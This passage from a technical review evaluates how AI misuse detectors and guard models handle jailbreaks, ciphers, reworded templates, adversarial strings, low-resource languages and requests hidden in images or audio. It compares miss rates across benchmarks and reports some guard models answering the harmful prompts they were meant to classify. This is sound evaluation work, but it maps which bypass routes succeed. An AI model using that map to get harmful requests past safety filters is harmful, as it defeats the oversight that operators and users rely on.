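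Coverage can be high even when entropy is high. If one form accounts for 90% of attacks and a million equally rare forms share the rest, the entropy is about 2.5 bits, but a rule for the common form catches 90% of attacks. The correlation is based on only eight models and one benchmark, and by Zhang's formula, an entropy estimate for Gemini would need at least 226 attacks. The ceiling holds if each rule catches only one form. The experiment is better evidence that rules written for one model's attacks can miss another's.

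### Why a trained detector may miss a new attack

A trained classifier or guard model can learn one rule that covers many forms, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it in the same way. When an evaluation finds that such a detector misses more of the new attacks, there are several possible reasons:

- **New wording.** The attack works in a familiar way, but the text looks different. A role-play jailbreak with a freshly written preamble is an example.
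- **A new method.** The developers trained the detector on role-play, and the attacker sends the request in cipher.
- **A different definition of harm.** The evaluator counts something as an attack that the developers consider harmless or outside the detector's task.

An evaluator can check whether a jailbreak explains a miss by giving the detector the same request without the jailbreak. If the detector misses that too, the jailbreak is not the main problem, and the developers and the evaluator may disagree about what the detector should flag.

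### The same requests in altered form

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 detectors on 100 blatantly unsafe requests in English. Thirteen were guard models, and the other two were the general model Mistral-7B with different instructions. On average, the detectors missed 7% of the requests in their original wording, so disagreement about what counts as harmful can explain little of how they performed once the researchers altered the requests.

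The table gives the share of requests that detectors miss if the attacker uses the most successful variant for each request. Llama Guard 3 accounted for over half of all guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of February 2025. Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guard models.

| Alteration | Variants | Average of 15 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
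| None | – | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Typing errors in key words | 5 | 31% | 20% | 5% |
| Disguised key words | 6 | 42% | 32% | 4% |
| Euphemism and indirect wording | 1 | 30% | 32% | 6% |
| Ciphers | 3 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates from the web | 84 | 61% | 100% | 1% |
| A published story-within-a-story template | 5 | 39% | 15% | 2% |
| The same template, reworded | 5 | 82% | 68% | 52% |

The rows do not rank the methods by difficulty, because an attacker with 84 templates has more chances than one with three ciphers. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of requests in an average template, but each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one template, so 90% recall on a slice gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. We should expect roughly this result, since if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 84 succeeds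 would be 1 − 0.9⁸⁴, or more than 99.9%.

The story template is the clearest test of new wording. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote it but kept its logic, the share of harmful requests that Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed rose from 2% to 52%. When they put 100 harmless requests into the original template, the same model flagged at least 99% of them in three of the template's five versions, so it was largely reacting to the template rather than the request inside. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that Granite Guardian's training data contained this template or similar ones. They suspect the same of Google's ShieldGemma, but the evidence is weaker because ShieldGemma passed every harmless request in the original template.

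Granite Guardian's good results on disguised words have a similar explanation. With one of the six disguises, its four versions also flagged 92% to 99% of the harmless requests.

The ciphers are a new attack method for most of these detectors, and the results on harmless requests show that the detectors could rarely read the ciphers. In seven cases, a detector caught all 100 unsafe requests in a particular cipher but also flagged all 100 harmless requests in that cipher.

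Detectors can also miss new examples of an attack method they were trained on. IBM had trained Granite Guardian on attacks that add a meaningless string to a request. Bassani and Sanchez used a program to search for new strings that would fool each of 15 detectors, including four versions of Granite Guardian. One-token strings fooled the 15 detectors 44.5% of the time on average, and four-token strings got past the Granite Guardian versions at least 93% of the time. This is a harder test than an ordinary new attack because each string is made to exploit the weaknesses of the detector being tested.

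The researchers warn against reading the low miss rates as general robustness. Their 100 requests are so blatant that the same detectors would probably miss a larger share of subtler requests.

### Detectors that catch the jailbreak and miss the request

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built BELLS, a benchmark that separately varies how harmful a request is and whether it comes inside a jailbreak. It has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. The 330 harmful prompts cover 11 categories, with 30 in each. They turned the plain prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three types. Of the harmful jailbreaks, 3,557 use stories or role-play, 548 transform the text (by encoding or reversing it, for example), and 60 come from a language model that rewrites a request until it works.

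The paper's main results table appears to have its two recall columns the wrong way round. It gives LLM Guard, an open-source product, 79.9% on plain requests, but the breakdown by category puts that rate between 0% and 3.3%. With the columns exchanged, the results for the five specialised products and GPT-4 are:

| Detector | Harmful requests in jailbreaks | Plain harmful requests | Plain harmless requests flagged |
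|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a detailed instruction) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4 with a one-line instruction | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

LLM Guard would pass a plain question about building a bomb but would probably flag the same question inside a jailbreak. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the BELLS team's post about the benchmark, reports that some products flag questions in jailbreak templates even when they only ask for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard did well against more sophisticated jailbreaks, but its recall fell to 0% on simple encodings.

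LLM Guard missed the encodings, which a jailbreak detector should catch because they are a jailbreak method. It also missed plain requests, but these fall outside the task of a detector built only to find jailbreaks, as they do for Prompt Guard 2. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real misuse filter must handle all these threats. That is a good reason for an operator not to rely on LLM Guard alone, but it doesn't show that the product failed to generalise.

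The overall BELLS score makes such gaps hard to see. It gives a quarter of the weight to each type of recall and half to avoiding false alarms, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. Lakera Guard catches two thirds of the plain harmful requests and LLM Guard almost none, yet their overall scores are 0.81 and 0.70.

Definitions of harm differ even among detectors that are supposed to judge content. GPT-4 flagged all the plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of the requests in the category "expert advice". Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 20% of the advice requests and DeepSeek V3 flagged 3.3%, and no system reached 50%. Mariaccia and colleagues had used GPT-4 to help label the dataset, and human reviewers then checked the harmful prompts. The most likely explanation is that most of the advice requests fall outside these models' definitions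 of harm when someone simply asks them for a verdict.

One reply to the post questions whether flagging harmless requests written as jailbreaks is a problem, since ordinary users don't write jailbreaks. The commenter would measure recall on very harmful questions that the protected model would answer, at a very low false positive rate on real traffic. The BELLS team replies that fiction writers use elaborate prompts for harmless purposes, and that a good detector should distinguish a convoluted request for a pancake recipe from one for bomb instructions. Another commenter doubts the low false positive rates of the general models. The published harmless examples, such as what to do about a snake bite, may be too easy to reveal overcautious judges.

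### Harmful intent or the form of a jailbreak?

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer benchmark from the same project, covers 33 systems, and general models no longer lead on plain requests. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of 1,100 plain harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones, and the best general models did no better. Guard models have probably improved, but the comparison has also changed. The 2025 ranking tested jailbreak detectors on plain requests, whereas the new benchmark runs most specialised systems only on the task they were built for.

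To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues combined 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests with 13 techniques, which gave 6,406 prompts, and also used three other collections. They label a harmless request inside a jailbreak as harmless because they want to measure how well detectors recognize harmful intent. By this standard, Lakera Guard catches 95.3% of the attacks but flags 81.9% of the harmless prompts. All five dedicated detectors flag more than 25% of the harmless prompts, although Prompt Guard 2 exceeds 25% only because of one collection whose harmless prompts all contain the same sentence.

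An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever the request, would count most of Lakera Guard's false alarms as correct. This would change the detector's score but not its verdicts. The benchmark's labels better suit an operator who serves novelists.

Detectors still have trouble with new methods under these labels. The median detection rate was 11.6% for the least detected of the 13 techniques, which disguises text visually. Only two of the 19 systems caught at least half of these attacks, and both also flagged most of the harmless prompts disguised the same way.

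### A guard model's fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025) reports some of the largest drops in accuracy on new attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. He tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts present a request as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, falling from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young suggests it may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

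But accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, and the new set has 135 and 10. A guard that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a gap of 31.6 points, even though its recall would be zero on both.

The published totals are enough to estimate recall. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most ten of those were harmless. So it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new attacks, which is 29% to 36%. That leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public attacks, or about 90%. The same calculation works for the other eight models for which Young gives both accuracies:

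| Guard model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Recall, public | Recall, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8.2% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 10.2% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 5.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4.1% |
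| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |

Qwen3Guard and several other detectors do catch a smaller share of new attacks than of known ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall stays near 21%, and its 26-point gap comes from the mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also shows no clear loss of recall, but it wrongly flags a third of the harmless prompts. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B catches almost as many of the new attacks and makes about a third as many errors on harmless prompts, so it would be the better choice for many operators despite its larger gap.

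The recalculation relies on Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The rows for harmless prompts in his dataset description add up to 610, but the category sizes in his error analysis match the stated totals, so the totals are probably right. The error still makes the dataset description less trustworthy.

A bigger problem is that a guard model may be applying its own policy correctly when it calls some of the new prompts safe. One "attack" asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. In another, a student preparing for a toxicology exam asks for the symptoms of common poisons. In a third, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Young reports that the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another, but the guards' developers might have chosen different labels.

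Other new prompts are clearly improper, such as a request for ways to extract confidential information from a competitor's employees. Guard models did especially badly on the 28 business prompts, where 96.8% of their responses were wrong. There are no plainly worded versions of the same requests for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this comes from the business setting and how much from different ideas of harm.

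Some guard models sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them. When a prompt asked for an example of a fake news article, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B wrote one. Young estimates that this happened in 11.1% of cases for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 13.6% for Nemotron-Safety-8B, based on an automatic search for long conversational responses and a manual check of a sample.

### Had the guard models seen the public prompts before?

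Young suggests that contamination may explain some of the falls in performance. A benchmark is contaminated when its test prompts, or close copies, are in a detector's training data, so the detector can score well by remembering them. Developers could have trained on any of the public collections in the study, but Young accepts that the results do not prove contamination. The new prompts also differ in style and subject, which could produce the same gap.

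Inspecting a detector's training data would show whether it was trained on a given attack family. PIGuard's published data, for example, contains most of InjecAgent's attack instructions. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of many guard models, so they have to look for indirect evidence.

Qwen3Guard-8B missed only about 56 of the 1,100 plain harmful requests in the BELLS-O benchmark. About 680 of the requests were newly written, by people or by a language model. Even if every miss was among these, the model caught more than 90% of them, so it does not depend on having seen a request before. Its fall in Young's test therefore probably has more to do with the content and phrasing of the new prompts than with their novelty. The two studies may also have counted its answers differently. Waibl and colleagues treated its middle label, "Controversial", as a flag, while Young mentions only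 "Safe" and "Unsafe" in describing how he read the answers.

A benchmark can favour a detector even if none of its text appears in the detector's training data. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from the company Mistral, prompted as a judge, caught about 97% of the harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. An uncensored version of another Mistral model had written the benchmark's synthetic requests. When Waibl and colleagues used a model from outside the test to paraphrase these 380 requests, the judge's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the judge had been picking up traces of the other Mistral model's writing style.

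## Does detection carry over to other languages?

The first Prompt Guard caught none of the 315 Bengali prompts in the *SoK* test, but the language may not be the reason. The prompts may have come from MultiJail, a 2023 benchmark of mostly plain harmful requests, which has exactly 315 prompts in each of ten languages, including Bengali. Prompt Guard is designed to detect jailbreak techniques, and in the BELLS test it caught only 4.9% of plain harmful requests in English. If the Bengali prompts did come from MultiJail, it would probably have missed nearly all of them in English too. An evaluator has to run the same prompts in English to tell whether the language caused the misses.

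Many results on multilingual safety measure whether the guarded model itself refuses a harmful request, not whether a detector flags it, and the two can differ. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request in Javanese can't give a useful answer to it, but a detector with the same limitation may let the request through to a larger model that does understand it. The detector may also flag everything in Javanese, as some guard models did with ciphers.

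### How a detector can work in a language it never trained on

Most multilingual detectors start from a language model pretrained on text in many languages, with a shared vocabulary and one set of weights. XLM-R, for example, covers 100 languages. It turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors even when their languages differ.

Suppose a detector flags a text with vector h if the score w·h + b is above zero, where the weights w and the constant b were learned from English examples. If the Galician translation of a request has the vector h′, its score differs from the English one by w·(h′ − h), which is at most the length of w times the distance between the two vectors. If the vectors are close, the detector will therefore flag the Galician version of any request that scores well above zero in English, even without training on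 Galician attacks. If Galician shifts the vectors of all texts far enough in the direction of w, the detector will also flag harmless ones.

The vectors are less likely to line up in low-resource languages, which have little text available for pretraining. Detection can also suffer because models like XLM-R split rare words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and in a language with many word endings, those pieces can carry little meaning. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) offer this as a possible reason their detector did worse in Icelandic than in Galician or Slovenian, although all three use the Latin alphabet.

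Training a detector on a related language helps, but training on an unrelated one works almost as well. In the same study, a detector trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 86.3 on six Indian languages, against 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. On six East and South-East Asian languages, the Chinese-trained detector averaged 85.8 and the Hindi-trained one 85.1.

### CREST, trained on 13 languages and aimed at 100

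Bansal and Mishra, of the security company Repello AI, chose training languages for CREST by translating MultiJail into 100 languages, averaging XLM-R's vectors for each language and sorting the languages into eight clusters. They took one or two high-resource languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 labelled examples into them. Then they fine-tuned XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe.

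CREST performed about as well in high-resource languages it had not trained on as in those it had. The larger version had an average F1 of 85.7 in German and 85.6 in Spanish, which were in its training data, and 86.1 in French and Italian and 85.3 in Portuguese, which were not.

The harder test used 11 low-resource languages absent from the training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. The right-hand column averages the published F1 scores of the larger version over those languages:

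| Test set | English | Mean of 11 unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RedTeam-2K | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| JBB-Judge | 88.7 | 86.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 78.1 | 73.7 |
| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 |

The overall loss is less than two points, but F1 does not reflect false alarms on some of these sets. HarmBench, RedTeam-2K and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests. If every test item is an attack, precision is always 100%, so a detector can flag all unfamiliar text without lowering its score. F1 drops by about four points on Aegis 2.0 and JBB-Behaviors, which also contain harmless items. This suggests that CREST raises more false alarms in unfamiliar languages, but confirming it would require false positive rates for each language.

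JBB-Behaviors normally has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a detector that flags everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7. The smaller version of CREST had an F1 between 62.4 and 67.3 in five of the eleven languages, hardly better than that by this measure. Its F1 in English was only 70.4.

The same doubt applies to prompts that switch between languages. On CSRT, a collection of such attacks, the larger CREST scored 92.5, while Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9, down from an average of 85.8 on the six English sets. CREST may be better at recognizing harmful requests in mixed-language text, or it may be more likely to flag any text that looks odd. Testing it on harmless mixed-language prompts would help show which explanation is right.

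### Prompt Guard 2 on translated jailbreaks

For jailbreak techniques rather than harmful content, the main public figures are Meta's own. Chennabasappa and colleagues machine-translated their private English test set into eight other languages and compared three detectors:

| Detector | AUROC, English | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUROC, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
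| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.98 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

The 86-million-parameter detector, which starts from a multilingual model, performed no worse on the translated set than in English. The smaller one starts from a model in an English-language series, and it ranked 5.8% of attack–harmless pairs in the wrong order on the translated set, compared with 0.5% in English. An operator who chose the smaller detector for its speed, based on its English AUROC, would get worse detection in other languages than the larger one provides.

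Meta gives no recall for the translated set, but the AUROC sets limits on it. The AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. Let r be the recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Over the first 1% of the axis, recall is at most r, and over the other 99% it is at most 1, so

AUROC ≤ 0.01·r + 0.99

With an AUROC of 0.995, r must be at least 50%, which is a useful guarantee but much weaker than the 97.5% in English. For the small version, by the same kind of reasoning, r could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Both ranges are for the eight languages pooled, so r could be far lower in one language than in the rest.

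### Guard models, language by language

PolyGuard is a guard model for 17 languages, and its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, is the usual benchmark for multilingual guards. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), it contains 1,709 conversations, each in all 17 languages. The share of unsafe answers is therefore the same in every language, which makes F1 scores comparable between them. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists these scores for labelling the model's answers:

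| Guard model | English | Lowest language listed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 78.4 | 76.6 (Chinese) | 77.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 77.7 | 70.4 (Chinese, Russian) | 74.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.6 (Arabic) | 65.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5 | 44.4 (Arabic) | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 46.8 (Arabic) | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 51.3 | 43.6 (Arabic) | 46.8 |

WildGuard was trained on English data, and its score drops by 30 points in Arabic. Qwen3Guard's score drops by less than two points in every listed language. Llama Guard 4 loses more outside English than Llama Guard 3 does, so a newer version isn't always the safer choice for languages other than English.

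These tables come from developers of competing guard models. Their averages match those in *HaloGuard 2.0* so closely that both probably come from the same measurements. *HaloGuard 2.0* also compares its scores for five guards with scores from a different protocol. Four of the guards' scores agree within two points, but ShieldGemma-9B scores 31.8 under one protocol and 46.8 under the other.

The languages in the table are not usually considered low-resource. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims support for 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up nearly half of the training data, and all languages outside the 13 it lists separately make up only 5.6%. Detection in most of the 119 must therefore depend largely on what the underlying model learned in pretraining.

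RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, covers more languages than PolyGuardPrompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that PolyGuard's F1 on RTP-LX is 87.5 in English, 89.9 in Russian, 80.2 in Indonesian and 76.6 in a group of other languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard scored 85.7 in the corresponding group, three points below English. The drop from English is larger on RTP-LX, probably because it includes languages outside PolyGuard's 17.

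The rule for counting flags can affect a detector's score more than the language does. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.52 for Qwen3Guard-8B on RTP-LX prompts, while *PGuard* (2026) reports 0.877. *SingGuard* used the loose mode, which counts the label "Controversial" as safe. The 0.877 probably comes from counting that label as a flag. On PolyGuardPrompts, where both modes have per-language scores, English leads every other listed language by only three to six points.

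Prompted judges also do worse outside English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to decide whether answers to national-security requests were harmful, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. For 13 of the 14, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was lower on translated Korean than on the original English. Claude Opus 4.5's κ fell from 0.80 to 0.65. The answers differed between languages, so the Korean ones may have been harder to judge. But Korean has plenty of training text, and three of the models that did worse were built for Korean users.

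### Do the guarded models still refuse less?

The belief that safety fails in low-resource languages comes largely from work on refusals. The 2023 MultiJail paper found that models of the time gave unsafe answers substantially more often when harmful requests were in low-resource languages.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 13 newer models and 81,900 answers. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the difference comes from three models, Llama 3.1 8B (a gap of 17.4 points), EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8). The average gap for the other ten is about zero. According to the paper, the gap is within one point for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. It also describes all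 13 models as releases of 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. The gap has closed for most of the large models in the test, but not for every model in use.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that some models are now less safe in English than in other languages. They ran MultiJail ten times on each of 61 configurations of closed models, and 22 configurations had their highest rate of unsafe answers in English. Across all Grok configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many GPT models were still least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

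The 22 configurations come from fewer than 22 models, since most models appear with four different sampling settings. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal, this time with fewer from Grok and eight from GPT. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it had not understood the prompts. It had failed to understand in 2.2% of cases, and after correcting for this, Grok still did 6 to 9 points worse in English than in the low-resource languages.

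To separate the possible causes, they used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together:

P(safe answer) = σ( α_i · [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

Here θ_j is the general safety of model j, and δ_jL is its adjustment in language L. β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ_L is the extra difficulty of language L, and τ_iL is the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The factor α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. After accounting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. An average for each language would hide these prompts, the hardest of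 which often concerned theft or weapons.

None of these refusal results can be used as an entry in a detector's coverage vector, because they don't measure the detector's recall. An operator whose model now refuses well in Swahili may have less need for a detector in that language, but the detector's recall there is still unknown.

### Translation errors and native usage

Nearly all the tests above use translated prompts. If a translation loses the harmful meaning, a detector correctly lets the prompt through, but the test counts this as a miss. In MultiJail, native speakers found "hot-wire a car" translated as "warm a car" and "roofie a drink" as "steal a drink". They rated 40 of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible. If all 40 had become harmless, a perfect detector would score 95.8% recall on the 945.

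Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations are not the main reason particular prompts are harder in one language. They matter more for individual prompts and probably for languages with weaker translation systems. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model scored 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. A test set in Hausa may therefore contain more errors than one in German, which would exaggerate the difference in detection between the two languages.

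A well-translated prompt can still be a poor test if it doesn't fit the culture. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American racial slurs or social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. A more serious problem for detectors is probably that translating English prompts will not produce the local name of a drug, a scam that depends on a national payment system, or the spellings people use when they type their language in Latin letters.

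The few results on locally written material are mixed. On IndicSafe, a set of Indian texts with local safety labels, the larger CREST scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on their English translations, so the language itself lowered its score by about three points. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, another set with region-specific labels, it scored 56.8 and Llama Guard scored 26.9. Bansal and Mishra attribute CREST's low score to its reliance on translated data, but WalledGuard, an English-only detector, scored 67.4 in their test on the same set. At least part of CREST's low score therefore probably comes from different ideas of what is harmful.

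Detectors built mainly on English clearly lose recall or ranking quality in other languages, even widely spoken ones such as Arabic. The best multilingual guard models lose only a few points on translated prompts in the languages that developers usually test. For languages like Hausa and Pashto, the evidence is mostly CREST's own machine-translated tests, which do not report recall and false alarms separately. These results do not show that every detector does worse in every low-resource language. An operator with many Hausa-speaking users would learn more from testing on a few hundred real messages, including harmless ones, labeled by native speakers.

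## Does detection carry over to images and audio?

A detector that has never trained on Hausa at least receives the Hausa text. An image or a recording may not reach the detector at all. Suppose a school kitchen uses software to flag recipes that contain nuts, and a parent sends a photo of a handwritten recipe with the message "Could you bake this on Friday?" The software could miss the nuts for different reasons, depending on how it works:

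- A text-only detector receives the message but not the photo. Its recall on photographed recipes is undefined.
- A pipeline turns the photo into text and runs a text detector on the result. If the caption is "a handwritten recipe next to a cake", it leaves out the nuts, and the text detector has nothing to find.
- A multimodal detector processes the photo itself. If it learned the task mostly from typed recipes, it may recognise the word "walnut" but not the walnuts on top of a cake.

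Training on more photos could improve the multimodal detector, but it couldn't help the text-only one.

### Text guards and pictures of text

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied refusals across languages, tested what happens when a harmful request arrives as an image in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They sent 100 HarmBench requests, with the wording undisguised, once as ordinary text and once as an image of the same words accompanied by the text "Answer the question shown in the image." They did the same with 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 hard negatives. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images.

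| Guard model | Sent as | Harmful blocked | Hard negatives blocked | Ordinary harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| WildGuard | Image | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Image | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Text | 99% | 76% | 14% |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Image | 99% | 81% | 11% |

The zeros don't measure how well the text guards recognise harm, because the test software drops the image before it calls them. They receive the same seven-word sentence 300 times and return the same verdict each time. An evaluator who tested only the harmful requests might have reported a recall of 0% and looked for better training data. As with the tool schemas that Prompt Guard 2 cannot process, the entry depends on how the operator connects the detector, and software that extracts text from images could make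 it measurable.

GuardReasoner-VL's detection didn't drop on images of typed words, and its false positives depended far more on how alarming the harmless prompts seemed than on whether they came as text or images. But typed words are about the easiest images a multimodal guard could get, so we can't infer from this result how it would do on photographs.

### Refusals the guard did not cause

An operator may not notice an undefined entry, because the model behind the guard can refuse on its own. With the requests sent as images to InternVL3-8B, an open model that accepts images, the system with WildGuard refused 91 of 100 and the system with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100. GuardReasoner-VL had blocked 99 of them and WildGuard none. Zhang and colleagues could tell these apart because a guard's fixed refusal message replaces the model's answer. They calculate the guard's share of the refusals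 as

share = blocks by the guard / (blocks by the guard + refusals by the model)

For WildGuard, this share ranged from 0% to 99% on the same models and requests. It was 0% when the requests arrived as images. When they arrived as text disguised as code to complete or as a logic problem, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so its share was 41% to 45%. It reached 99% only when the evaluators gave WildGuard the original plain request and gave the model the disguised one. A guard in real use would not receive the plain request, because the attacker never sends it.

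A guard can have a high share and still prevent little harm. On the undisguised text requests, WildGuard's share was 100% with both InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, another open model. Without a guard, InternVL3 gave harmful answers to 5 of the 100 requests and Pixtral to 45, and WildGuard prevented all of them. Evaluators therefore also need to run the same prompts, in the same form, without the detector. For images, Pixtral gave 60 harmful answers with no guard, 59 with WildGuard and 2 with GuardReasoner-VL.

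The control also has to be recent. In early 2026, models with no defence gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests in images than to the same requests in text. When Zhang and colleagues collected the data again in August, the difference had disappeared, possibly because the companies had updated their models. Across eight combinations of model and attack, the rate of harmful answers with an image ranged from 13 points lower to 4 points higher than with text alone. But in that comparison the image only repeated a request that was still in the text field, so the results don't isolate the effect of moving a request into an image. When undisguised requests arrived only as images, Pixtral gave 60 harmful answers, compared with 45 for the same requests in text. These results measure the models' own refusals, not the recall of any detector.

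### What captions and transcripts leave out

The recall of a pipeline depends on how much of the harmful content survives the conversion to text. Let s be the share of attacks for which it survives, r the text detector's recall on those, and f the share of the remaining attacks that it flags anyway. Then

recall = s·r + (1 − s)·f

An attack that loses its harmful part in conversion looks like harmless text, so f, the share of such attacks the detector flags, should be close to the false positive rate. If 70% of attacks survive conversion, the detector catches 95% of those (r), and f is 2%, the pipeline's recall is 67%. A perfect text detector would raise recall only to about 71%, so the developers would gain more from better captions.

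Audio is usually converted to a transcript. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) point out in *AudioGuard* that a transcript misses sounds without words, such as a scream or someone handling a weapon. It also doesn't show who is speaking, although a false statement can be much more harmful in the cloned voice of a public figure. Their detector therefore has two parts. SoundGuard analyses the waveform for dangerous sounds and speaker features, and ContentGuard transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to a text guard. A final step combines the results according to the application. For example, a voice-cloning service may mainly need to block certain speakers, while a voice chat needs to check the words.

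Kang and colleagues report a 15% gain in accuracy over Google's Gemini 3 as a judge, at nearly half the latency. They built a benchmark of more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages, but kept unsafe clips only if existing transcript-only moderation had failed to flag them. A transcript-based detector would probably do worse on these clips than on ordinary recordings. The benchmark is therefore good for finding gaps, but operators can't use it to estimate how often a transcript would lose the harmful part in practice. This selection is less of a problem for the comparison with Gemini 3, which processes the audio directly.

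For images, Zhang and colleagues examined ECSO, a defence from 2024 that uses captions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the prompt as usual.
2. If the prompt includes an image, the model judges whether its own answer is harmful.
3. If so, the model describes the image and then answers again from the description, without the image.

If there is no image, ECSO returns the first answer unchanged. The researchers took text attacks disguised as code and attached an image that had nothing to do with the request. It was either a typed sentence about a mountain landscape or a blank white square. These are the shares of harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

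| | No image | Mountain sentence | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69% | 64% | 68% |
| ECSO | 68% | 5% | 8% |

ECSO's check switches on when any image is present, even the blank white square used as a control, which contains nothing to detect. Without that control, the 68% and the 5% could be mistaken for evidence that ECSO detects harm in images.

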